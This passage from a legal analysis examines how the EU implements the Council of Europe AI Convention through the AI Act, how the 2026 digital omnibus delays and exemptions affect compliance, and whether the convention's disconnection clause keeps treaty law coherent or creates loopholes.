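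If the agency applies the GDPR properly, the EU can probably defend its record in this case. That defence fails when a system affects groups of people without processing personal data. For example, a supermarket chain could use neighbourhood averages to decide which districts get home delivery and leave out those where most residents are Roma. The GDPR would not apply because the software handles no data about identifiable people. The race equality directive might let a resident sue afterwards, but no EU law would require the chain to look for the problem beforehand, which is the subject of Article 16 of the convention.

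The EU could fix most of this without new legislation. The Commission can add uses to Annex III within the areas already listed, which include access to essential private services. Renting a home would fit that area, and home delivery might. The convention gives the Commission a reason to add such uses, and other parties could ask for specific additions.

### The digital omnibus

The EU carries out the convention through the AI Act, so amending the Act changes how the EU does this. Nobody has to notify the other parties, who would find out from the EU's periodic reports or by following EU legislation.

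The first such change came less than eight weeks after the EU ratified the convention. On 8 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI. It resulted from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

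| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National test environments for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
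| Bans on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because both the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance and the national authorities were late. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" data or oversight meant, and authorities in different countries might have judged the guesses differently. The legislators maintained that the changes do not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks to achieve. That may be true of the rules that apply in 2029, but it is hard to accept for someone rejected by an untested recruitment system in 2027.

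Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless the supplier later makes significant changes to their design. Moving the start from August 2026 to December 2027 therefore adds 16 months' worth of systems to the exempt group. The legislators explained that the exemption applies to a type and model, not to individual copies. A company that lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Most companies update their software often, so many will lose the exemption, but it gives them a reason to avoid significant changes to old systems.

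Suppliers and users of older AI systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the high-risk rules, a date the omnibus left unchanged. If a public office in Ghent buys fraud-detection software in the spring of 2027, it can therefore use it for more than three years before those rules apply.

The right to an explanation also appears to be on hold. The omnibus left the start date for Article 86 at 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems in Annex III, and Article 111 exempts the companies and offices that use existing ones. Until December 2027, every such system counts as existing. The woman in Ghent would have to rely on the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions.

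Some of the other changes lower a requirement but still leave it well above the convention's standard. Companies used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. The convention only requires parties to encourage and promote digital skills, so the EU could lower this requirement without falling below the convention. It could also do so for test environments, which the convention encourages but does not strictly require.

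A third group of changes makes the EU's rules harder for outsiders to follow. The omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. By August 2027, it must also identify cases where other product laws give equal protection, so companies can skip parts of the AI Act. Both steps must preserve the Act's level of protection. If they do, the EU's compliance with the Convention will not suffer, but an official in Oslo or Tokyo who wants to check it will have to read several product laws as well as the AI Act.

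EU law can also change to protect people more. The Council's decision lists the 1985 product liability directive, which a 2024 directive replaces for products sold after 9 December 2026. The new directive expressly covers software, so people injured by a faulty AI system will find it easier to claim compensation. It does not cover discrimination, so it would not help the family in Lisbon.

### Could the delay breach the convention?

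The EU cannot yet breach the convention, because it is not in force. Until it is, the law of treaties requires a party that has ratified not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as long as entry into force is not unduly delayed. Postponing some of the AI Act's rules for 16 months while leaving its bans and the GDPR in place is far from defeating that object and purpose.

Whether the postponement of the AI Act's rules for Annex III matters under the convention may depend on when the convention takes effect. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, eight months before those rules apply. If the last of the four ratified in September 2027 or later, the convention could not enter into force until January 2028, after the rules begin to apply, and the postponement would not matter.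 The exemption for older systems would matter in either case.

In the first case, another party could argue that the convention has no transition period. The EU promised to apply the convention's main duties to companies through the AI Act, but the most important parts of the Act would not apply for eight months. Delays in preparing standards and authorities would be no defence, because they are internal EU matters.

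The EU would answer that the convention requires "measures" and gives parties a wide choice of them. For systems that process personal data, the GDPR already provides an assessment, a complaint procedure and some protection against automated decisions. Discrimination law and the AI Act's bans also apply. The EU can claim that phasing in detailed rules on top of these is a way of grading measures, which the convention allows. It could add that few other signatories have anything comparable.

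On the delay alone, the EU seems to have the better case, at least for a system like the one in Ghent, but that case would rest on the GDPR. In its declaration on companies, the EU named the AI Act as its means of keeping the promise and added only that other EU law "may also apply". The EU's first report will be misleading if it describes protections in the AI Act that do not yet cover most systems in use. To avoid this, the report would need to explain which duties the EU meets through the GDPR until the AI Act takes over.

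The permanent exemption for private systems is harder to justify under the convention than a temporary delay, because the convention requires risks to be managed throughout a system's life, regardless of when it was first sold. Suppose that in 2031 an employer uses a recruitment system that was sold in November 2027, has not changed since, and marks down women who have taken time off to care for children. The GDPR requires an assessment of the risks to applicants, but no EU law would have required the supplier to test the system for bias before selling it. Article 16 of the convention calls for such testing "where appropriate", and the EU classes recruitment as a high-risk use. The EU would have to explain why a test it considers necessary for a system sold in 2028 was inappropriate for one sold a few weeks earlier and still in use.

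Norway may face the same question. The legislators marked the omnibus as relevant to the European Economic Area, so Norway is likely to adopt the later dates and the exemption along with the AI Act. Its declaration does not refer to the Act, so Norway would find it even harder to argue that the promise extends only as far as the Act does. Norway is therefore also unlikely to complain about the EU. The United Kingdom or Canada would be better placed to raise the matter in the Conference of the Parties, if either had ratified and was confident about its own rules on recruitment software. Article 27(2) would not help the EU against either of them.

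## Do disconnection clauses keep the law coherent or open loopholes?

Both sides of this dispute appeal to coherence but define it differently. For the EU, the law is coherent if courts in Lyon and Munich apply the same rules to the same kind of case, while for most critics it is coherent if every party to a treaty applies that treaty. A disconnection clause makes the law more coherent in the EU's sense and somewhat less coherent in the critics' sense.

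Most critics of disconnection clauses are international lawyers. In 2006 Economides and Kolliopoulos called the clauses "une pratique critiquable" (a practice open to criticism) in the title of an article. Economides also belonged to the International Law Commission's study group on fragmentation, the splitting of international law into separate bodies of rules that may conflict. Jan Klabbers wrote in 2009 that the EU's preference for its own law was sometimes "a rather parochial one". The Council of Europe's lawyers collected these views in 2019, along with objections from Amnesty International and from a 2007 report to the Parliamentary Assembly that warned of "new divisions in Europe".

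The EU is the main defender of disconnection clauses. Kamala Dawar took a middle position in *Disconnection clauses*, a paper for a 2010 conference in Barcelona. Dawar argued that a group of parties can use such a clause to pursue a treaty's aims in a way that suits their circumstances. Dawar added that their separate arrangement may also undermine the treaty, but that drafters can prevent this when they write the clause.

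The International Law Commission did not settle the matter. Its *Report of the Study Group on Fragmentation of International Law* (2005) records that members disagreed about whether such clauses were legal and thought nobody could judge their effect in the abstract. According to a United Nations history of the work, the Commission "took note" of the group's 42 conclusions in 2006. That is weaker than adopting them, so neither side can cite them as binding.

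### Do members really face conflicting duties?

The EU first argues that, without a clause, its members would owe each other incompatible duties. True conflicts are rare. Even under the imaginary 2030 convention, Germany could satisfy both sets of rules by answering France within 10 days, unless EU law entitled someone to the full 30.

The one known court case involved television. To decide which broadcasters came under its jurisdiction, the United Kingdom had used the test in the Council of Europe's convention instead of the one in the Community's directive. It argued that any other approach would force members to break either their international duties or their Community ones. The Court of Justice rejected this defence in 1996 because member states cannot use treaty obligations to justify breaking a directive.

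The clause in the television convention helped the Commission here, since it meant that Britain did not have to apply the convention's test in its relations with other member states. But Britain still had to apply it to the same channels in its relations with Switzerland. According to Loïc Azoulai, whom Láncos cites, the development of Community law, which the clause protected, eventually led the Council of Europe to amend the convention to avoid fragmentation. The amendment made the two sets of rules coherent again by bringing the convention into line with Community law.

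A second case involved no conflict of duties. UNESCO's convention on the diversity of cultural expressions lets states regulate and subsidise to protect their own culture. Láncos reports that the Community wanted a disconnection clause to stop members from using the convention to restrict trade in cultural goods with each other. The members refused, probably because they saw the convention as a chance to protect their culture inside the Community.

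France could have obeyed both bodies of law by not restricting trade, because the convention permitted restrictions without requiring them. The clause's purpose would have been to deprive France of an argument against Community law. That argument would have had some force, since treaties that the EU has joined rank above its directives. Used this way, a disconnection clause helps the Commission in a dispute with national governments, and countries outside the EU have little reason to object.

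### What does the clause add to Article 41?

Koskenniemi (2006), the study group's chairman, finalised its analytical study, *Fragmentation of international law*. Láncos summarises the study as finding that disconnection clauses are not very different from changes to a treaty that some parties make among themselves. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention already allows such changes under certain conditions, so disconnection clauses might seem unnecessary.

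The Warsaw clause of 2005 follows Article 41 closely. It requires members to apply the treaty in full with other parties, which matches the condition that outsiders' rights stay intact, and its proviso on object and purpose matches the other condition. The clause adds certainty because the other parties agree in advance that the members may depart from the treaty. It also covers EU legislation, which fits Article 41 awkwardly because it is not an agreement between states.

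The third difference concerns notice. Article 41 requires states that modify a treaty among themselves to notify the other parties, even where the treaty allows the modification, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Warsaw clause does not mention notice, so a non-EU party could argue that the duty survives. The EU could reply that its members are not modifying anything, because the clause is the kind of rule on conflicts between treaties that Article 30 allows. The Council of Europe's lawyers also assumed in 2019 that disconnection clauses operate without notification.

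If the EU is right about this, the Warsaw clause mainly relieves EU members of a duty to explain themselves, which is hard to defend. The EU showed in 2008 that it could list the relevant legislation for CAHDI's legal advisers, so giving notice would take little effort.

Members could also stop applying the treaty to one another without a disconnection clause. Láncos suggests that if they did so consistently, believing that the law allowed it, a regional custom would eventually form. Outside parties could still complain of a breach, even if it did not affect them. The International Law Commission's report shows that establishing such a custom would be difficult. In the *Asylum* case of 1950, Colombia claimed that Latin America had its own rule, and the International Court of Justice dismissed the claim because Colombia had not proved the rule existed. The study group's memorandum also found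 it "very difficult to accept" that a regional rule could bind states without their consent.

Klabbers doubted that anyone would tolerate disconnection clauses from a state, and thought that even the United States would be severely criticized for shielding its domestic law. This comparison is partly unfair, because the United States does get treaties to accommodate its internal division of powers through federal clauses, which reduce what other countries can demand. But to use the AI Convention's federal clause, a government has to make a reservation that every other party can read.

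The comparison also raises the question of what kind of law EU law is. If it resembles a state's domestic law, Klabbers's complaint has force, because states cannot normally use domestic law to avoid a treaty. If it is an agreement among states, members may give it priority over the treaty on the same terms as any other group of parties, including the duty to give notice. The EU has good grounds to say its law is neither, since its institutions can bind a government to a measure it voted against. That is a reason to ask other parties for special treatment, but it gives the EU no right to it if they refuse.

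### Is the bloc's law stricter?

Many people would worry less about disconnection clauses if EU law always required more than the treaty. The Council of Europe's lawyers wrote that its standards and the EU's are generally consistent, and that parties may apply higher standards than a treaty contains. This makes the clauses look suspicious, because when a treaty sets a minimum, EU members can follow stricter EU law without a clause and would need one only where EU law required less.

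The argument works for a treaty of minimum standards, such as the Istanbul Convention, which the EU joined without a disconnection clause. It works less well for a treaty that does not set a minimum, such as one on which court hears a contract dispute. Rules of that kind are not stricter or weaker than one another, and two courts with different rules cause trouble even if both rules are sensible.

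In other fields, the answer depends on whose interests one considers. EU orders for electronic evidence suit a prosecutor because they are quick, but a suspect may prefer the cybercrime protocol's extra checks. The study group was less concerned about clauses that lead to "more favourable" rules, but that test can't be applied until someone decides whom the rules should favour.

In 2006, Amnesty International feared that the clauses would let the EU apply lower human rights standards than the Council of Europe's treaties. It asked the EU to drop them or to bind itself to whichever standard gave the highest protection. The 2010 tax clause came close to the second option, since it lets EU members use the treaty where the treaty allows wider cooperation than EU law.

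For human rights, Amnesty's formula would improve on the Warsaw proviso because it would protect each article, not just the treaty's general purpose. But equality and privacy can conflict, as in the Ghent welfare office's check for bias, and neither is simply the higher standard. The EU would probably also object that many of its rules set maximum as well as minimum requirements. If the AI Act sets the same requirements for developers in all 27 countries, always applying the higher standard would let each country's courts add to them.

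The AI Act provides evidence for both sides, since it is stricter than the AI Convention for developers of general-purpose models but weaker for some systems outside the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Who is harmed when members apply a lower rule?

The EU gave an assurance in 2005 that the clause would not reduce the rights of non-EU parties. That is largely true for reciprocal duties, such as exchanging records.

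Regulatory duties are different. Suppose the AI Convention is in force and Germany, France and Norway have joined it. A recruitment system in Munich marks down women who have spent time caring for children, and EU law is too weak to prevent this. One rejected applicant is Norwegian and another is French.

Norway can complain to Germany about how both women were treated, since the convention protects everyone whom the system affects. But Norway has little reason to spend diplomatic effort on the French applicant. France has more reason to act, but the clause requires it to deal with Germany under EU rules unless it can show that those rules prejudice the convention's object and purpose. The French applicant therefore loses most from the clause, because her own government is best placed to help her but has a weaker claim than Norway.

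Amnesty's objection covers people inside the bloc, but the EU's assurance does not, because it concerns the rights of outside parties. Analyzing a treaty by pairs of states, as the Court of Justice did in its energy rulings, also leaves out people inside the bloc. It can show that no outside government has lost anything even when they have lost protection that the treaty would have given them.

She has other remedies under EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights, and the disconnection clause does not affect the latter. The loss may therefore be small in practice, but it falls on the people a human rights treaty is meant to protect.

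The clause may also affect countries outside the EU indirectly. A company that meets a lower EU standard can sell the same system in Norway, although Norway can regulate it there. If the 27 EU governments apply a weaker rule for years, they may eventually argue that the treaty never required more.

### Rules that outsiders cannot see or change

Dawar sees a disconnection clause as a signal that some parties have parallel and potentially conflicting obligations. The EU tends to apply its own law among its members whether or not a treaty has such a clause. The Energy Charter Treaty had none, and EU governments still argued that it did not allow investors from one member state to bring arbitration claims against another. On this view, a clause helps other parties by telling them about a separate regime that they would otherwise discover later.

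Still, a disconnection clause signals that another regime exists without showing outsiders what is in it. Dawar thought that without full disclosure during negotiations, such a clause would at best be opaque and incoherent, and at worst create different standards for different parties. EU legislation is public, but an official in Tokyo needs to know which of thousands of EU acts govern a particular article of the treaty, and the Warsaw clause does not list them.

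Some drafters have been more precise. Under Article 20(2) of a 2003 protocol on liability for industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes, Community members apply their own rules "instead of articles 15 and 18". An outsider can see that every other article still applies among them.

Later changes to the members' rules are a harder case. According to Láncos's summary of Koskenniemi's study, the other parties accept a disconnection clause based on the members' rules as they know them at the time. The members should therefore not be free to amend those rules so far that they become incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

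The sensible compromise is to let the EU's rules change but apply the proviso to every version. Limiting the clause to EU rules in force when the treaty was signed would be unworkable, because each time the EU amended a directive, its members would have to go back to the old version or to the treaty. Under the AI Convention, the compromise would mean testing the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act against the proviso, even though the other parties had not seen those amendments when they negotiated the clause.

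Dawar seems too optimistic about drafting here. Dawar also held that a clause's impact depends on how the rules it refers to change, and drafters cannot foresee those changes. Drafters can require members to give notice of changes and can provide for someone to assess them. The AI Convention provides only a conference of governments, which can recommend an interpretation but cannot impose one.

The EU replies that its own courts provide a check. Its contribution to the CAHDI study, *Consequences of the So-Called "Disconnection Clause" in International Law*, cites a judgment that the Community must respect international law when it exercises its powers. Treaties the EU has joined also rank above directives, so a judge can set aside a directive that conflicts with one. But Maja Smrkolj argues that a disconnection clause overrides this ranking, which seems to undercut the EU's reply.

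The proviso partly restores the check. If an EU rule prejudices the treaty's object and purpose, the clause no longer protects the rule, and the treaty again ranks above it. A national court could ask the Court of Justice to decide whether a rule does this, but outside governments cannot bring such a case themselves. A clause with no proviso, such as the television one, would not offer even this route.

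### Would the EU stay out without a clause?

Defenders also argue that the clauses bring the EU and its members into treaties they would otherwise avoid. The record offers little support for this. The Community joined both the World Trade Organization and the UNESCO convention after its members had blocked a disconnection clause, and it never joined the television convention, which had one.

A disconnection clause may matter more for member states' participation in a treaty than for the EU's. Where a treaty touches the EU's common rules, governments generally need the EU's permission to join, and the Commission has an interest in withholding it until those rules are protected. The Commission proposed that member states ratify the cybercrime protocol after Article 15 had secured the use of EU law among them. This is only one example, and nobody knows what the Commission would have proposed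 if the negotiators had followed the lawyers' advice and relied on the general savings clause.

### Why name one bloc?

Critics make two complaints about equality. The first is that some parties apply different rules among themselves. The usual answer is that treaties often create different obligations for different parties, and all parties consented to this treaty. The second complaint is that only the EU gets this privilege. Consent is a less satisfying answer here, because the treaty could have offered the same privilege to every bloc.

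Other treaties have used neutral wording that doesn't single out one bloc. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade has special rules for customs unions in general. The 1995 UNIDROIT convention on stolen cultural objects covers "organizations of economic integration or regional bodies". In 2018 the Council of Europe itself wrote a neutral clause for data protection.

| Treaty | Who may use the clause | What it allows |
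|---|---|---|
| Stolen cultural objects, 1995 | Members of any regional body | They may declare that they will apply its rules among themselves |
| World Health Organization's health regulations, 2005 | Members of any regional economic integration organisation | They apply its common rules among themselves |
| Warsaw conventions, 2005 | EU members | They apply Community and EU rules among themselves |
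| Data protection protocol, 2018 | States bound by a regional organisation's harmonised rules | They may refuse to transfer personal data |
| AI Convention, 2024 | EU members, and others where EU rules bind them | They apply EU rules among themselves |

Naming the EU made some sense in treaties written mainly for Europe, where it was the obvious bloc to include. It is harder to justify in the AI Convention, which countries on several continents negotiated. The last sentence of Article 27(2) extends the clause to countries outside the EU, but only if EU rules bind them, so the clause still covers only one bloc's law.

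Two members of the South American trade bloc Mercosur, Argentina and Uruguay, helped to negotiate the AI Convention, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), and Uruguay has since signed it. If both joined and Mercosur later agreed on a common procedure for warning of dangerous AI systems, Argentina and Uruguay would have to meet the conditions of Article 41 of the Vienna Convention and notify the other parties, because Article 27(1) of the AI Convention covers only existing arrangements. If France and Germany joined, they could apply a new EU procedure on the same subject without telling anyone.

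Mercosur could not join the convention to protect its interests either. Once the convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers may invite any non-member "State" to join if it did not help draft the convention (European Commission, 2025). The text names the EU as a possible party but has no provision for any other organisation. This does not harm other blocs until one of them adopts its own AI rules, but fixing it would then require an amendment accepted by every party.

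A reasonable argument for naming a single bloc is that, under a neutral clause, every bloc that legislated would add another set of rules for outsiders to follow, making the treaty less uniform. CAHDI had a similar worry in 2008. Equality between blocs therefore conflicts with uniform application of the treaty, and a critic who wants both should ask for no clause at all.

The 1995 convention shows how to limit the damage. Any bloc's members can use its disconnection clause, but only after making a declaration, and only for provisions whose scope coincides with that of the bloc's rules. The declarations show other parties which states have opted out. They also make it possible to count how often the clause is used, which the Council of Europe's lawyers could not do for automatic clauses.

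The EU's request for 27 votes under the AI Convention raises a related objection. A disconnection clause treats the members as a unit with its own internal law, while 27 votes would treat them as separate parties. The World Trade Organization offers a precedent, since the EU has as many votes there as it has members, but those members are also full parties and there is no disconnection clause. Under the AI Convention, the EU could have the votes even if none of its members were parties.

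### Reading the AI Convention and the AI Act together

Scholars writing about the AI Convention since 2024 have focused more on how it fits with the EU AI Act than on loopholes. Parona, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*, finds "undeniable divergences" between the two but argues for treating them as complementary. Stoyanova thinks the convention's more abstract duties are not necessarily weaker than the AI Act's, and regards Article 27(2) as recognising a special relationship between the two texts.

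Stoyanova also proposes using EU law to interpret the convention. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider other rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". This approach could make the law more coherent without a disconnection clause, but much depends on which parties the phrase refers to.

The International Law Commission's study group discussed in 2005 who must be bound by other rules before those rules can inform a treaty's interpretation, and declined to choose between several answers. If every party to the treaty must be bound, the AI Act does not qualify, because it does not bind the United Kingdom or Japan as states. If only the two parties in a dispute must be bound, the AI Act could shape the convention's meaning between the EU and Norway, once Norway has adopted it, but not between the EU and Japan. The study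 group warned that this second approach could produce inconsistent interpretations, depending on which parties were in dispute. It would in effect create a disconnection clause through interpretation, without the proviso.

A third answer was that interpreters may use rules that all the parties have implicitly accepted or tolerated. The other parties did not accept the AI Act by agreeing to Article 27(2), though the EU might argue that they did. They agreed that EU members could apply EU rules to one another, and the same sentence preserves the convention's full application with everyone else. Interpreting the convention to require no more than the AI Act would take away what that sentence protects.

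The AI Convention could also influence the law in EU member states. Jacques Ziller, whom Stoyanova cites, expects the European Court of Human Rights to use it as an aid to interpretation. The court often relies on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all 27 EU members. If it relied on the AI Convention in a case about recruitment software, that treaty's standards could reach France and Germany even though neither has joined it. Article 27 would not prevent this.
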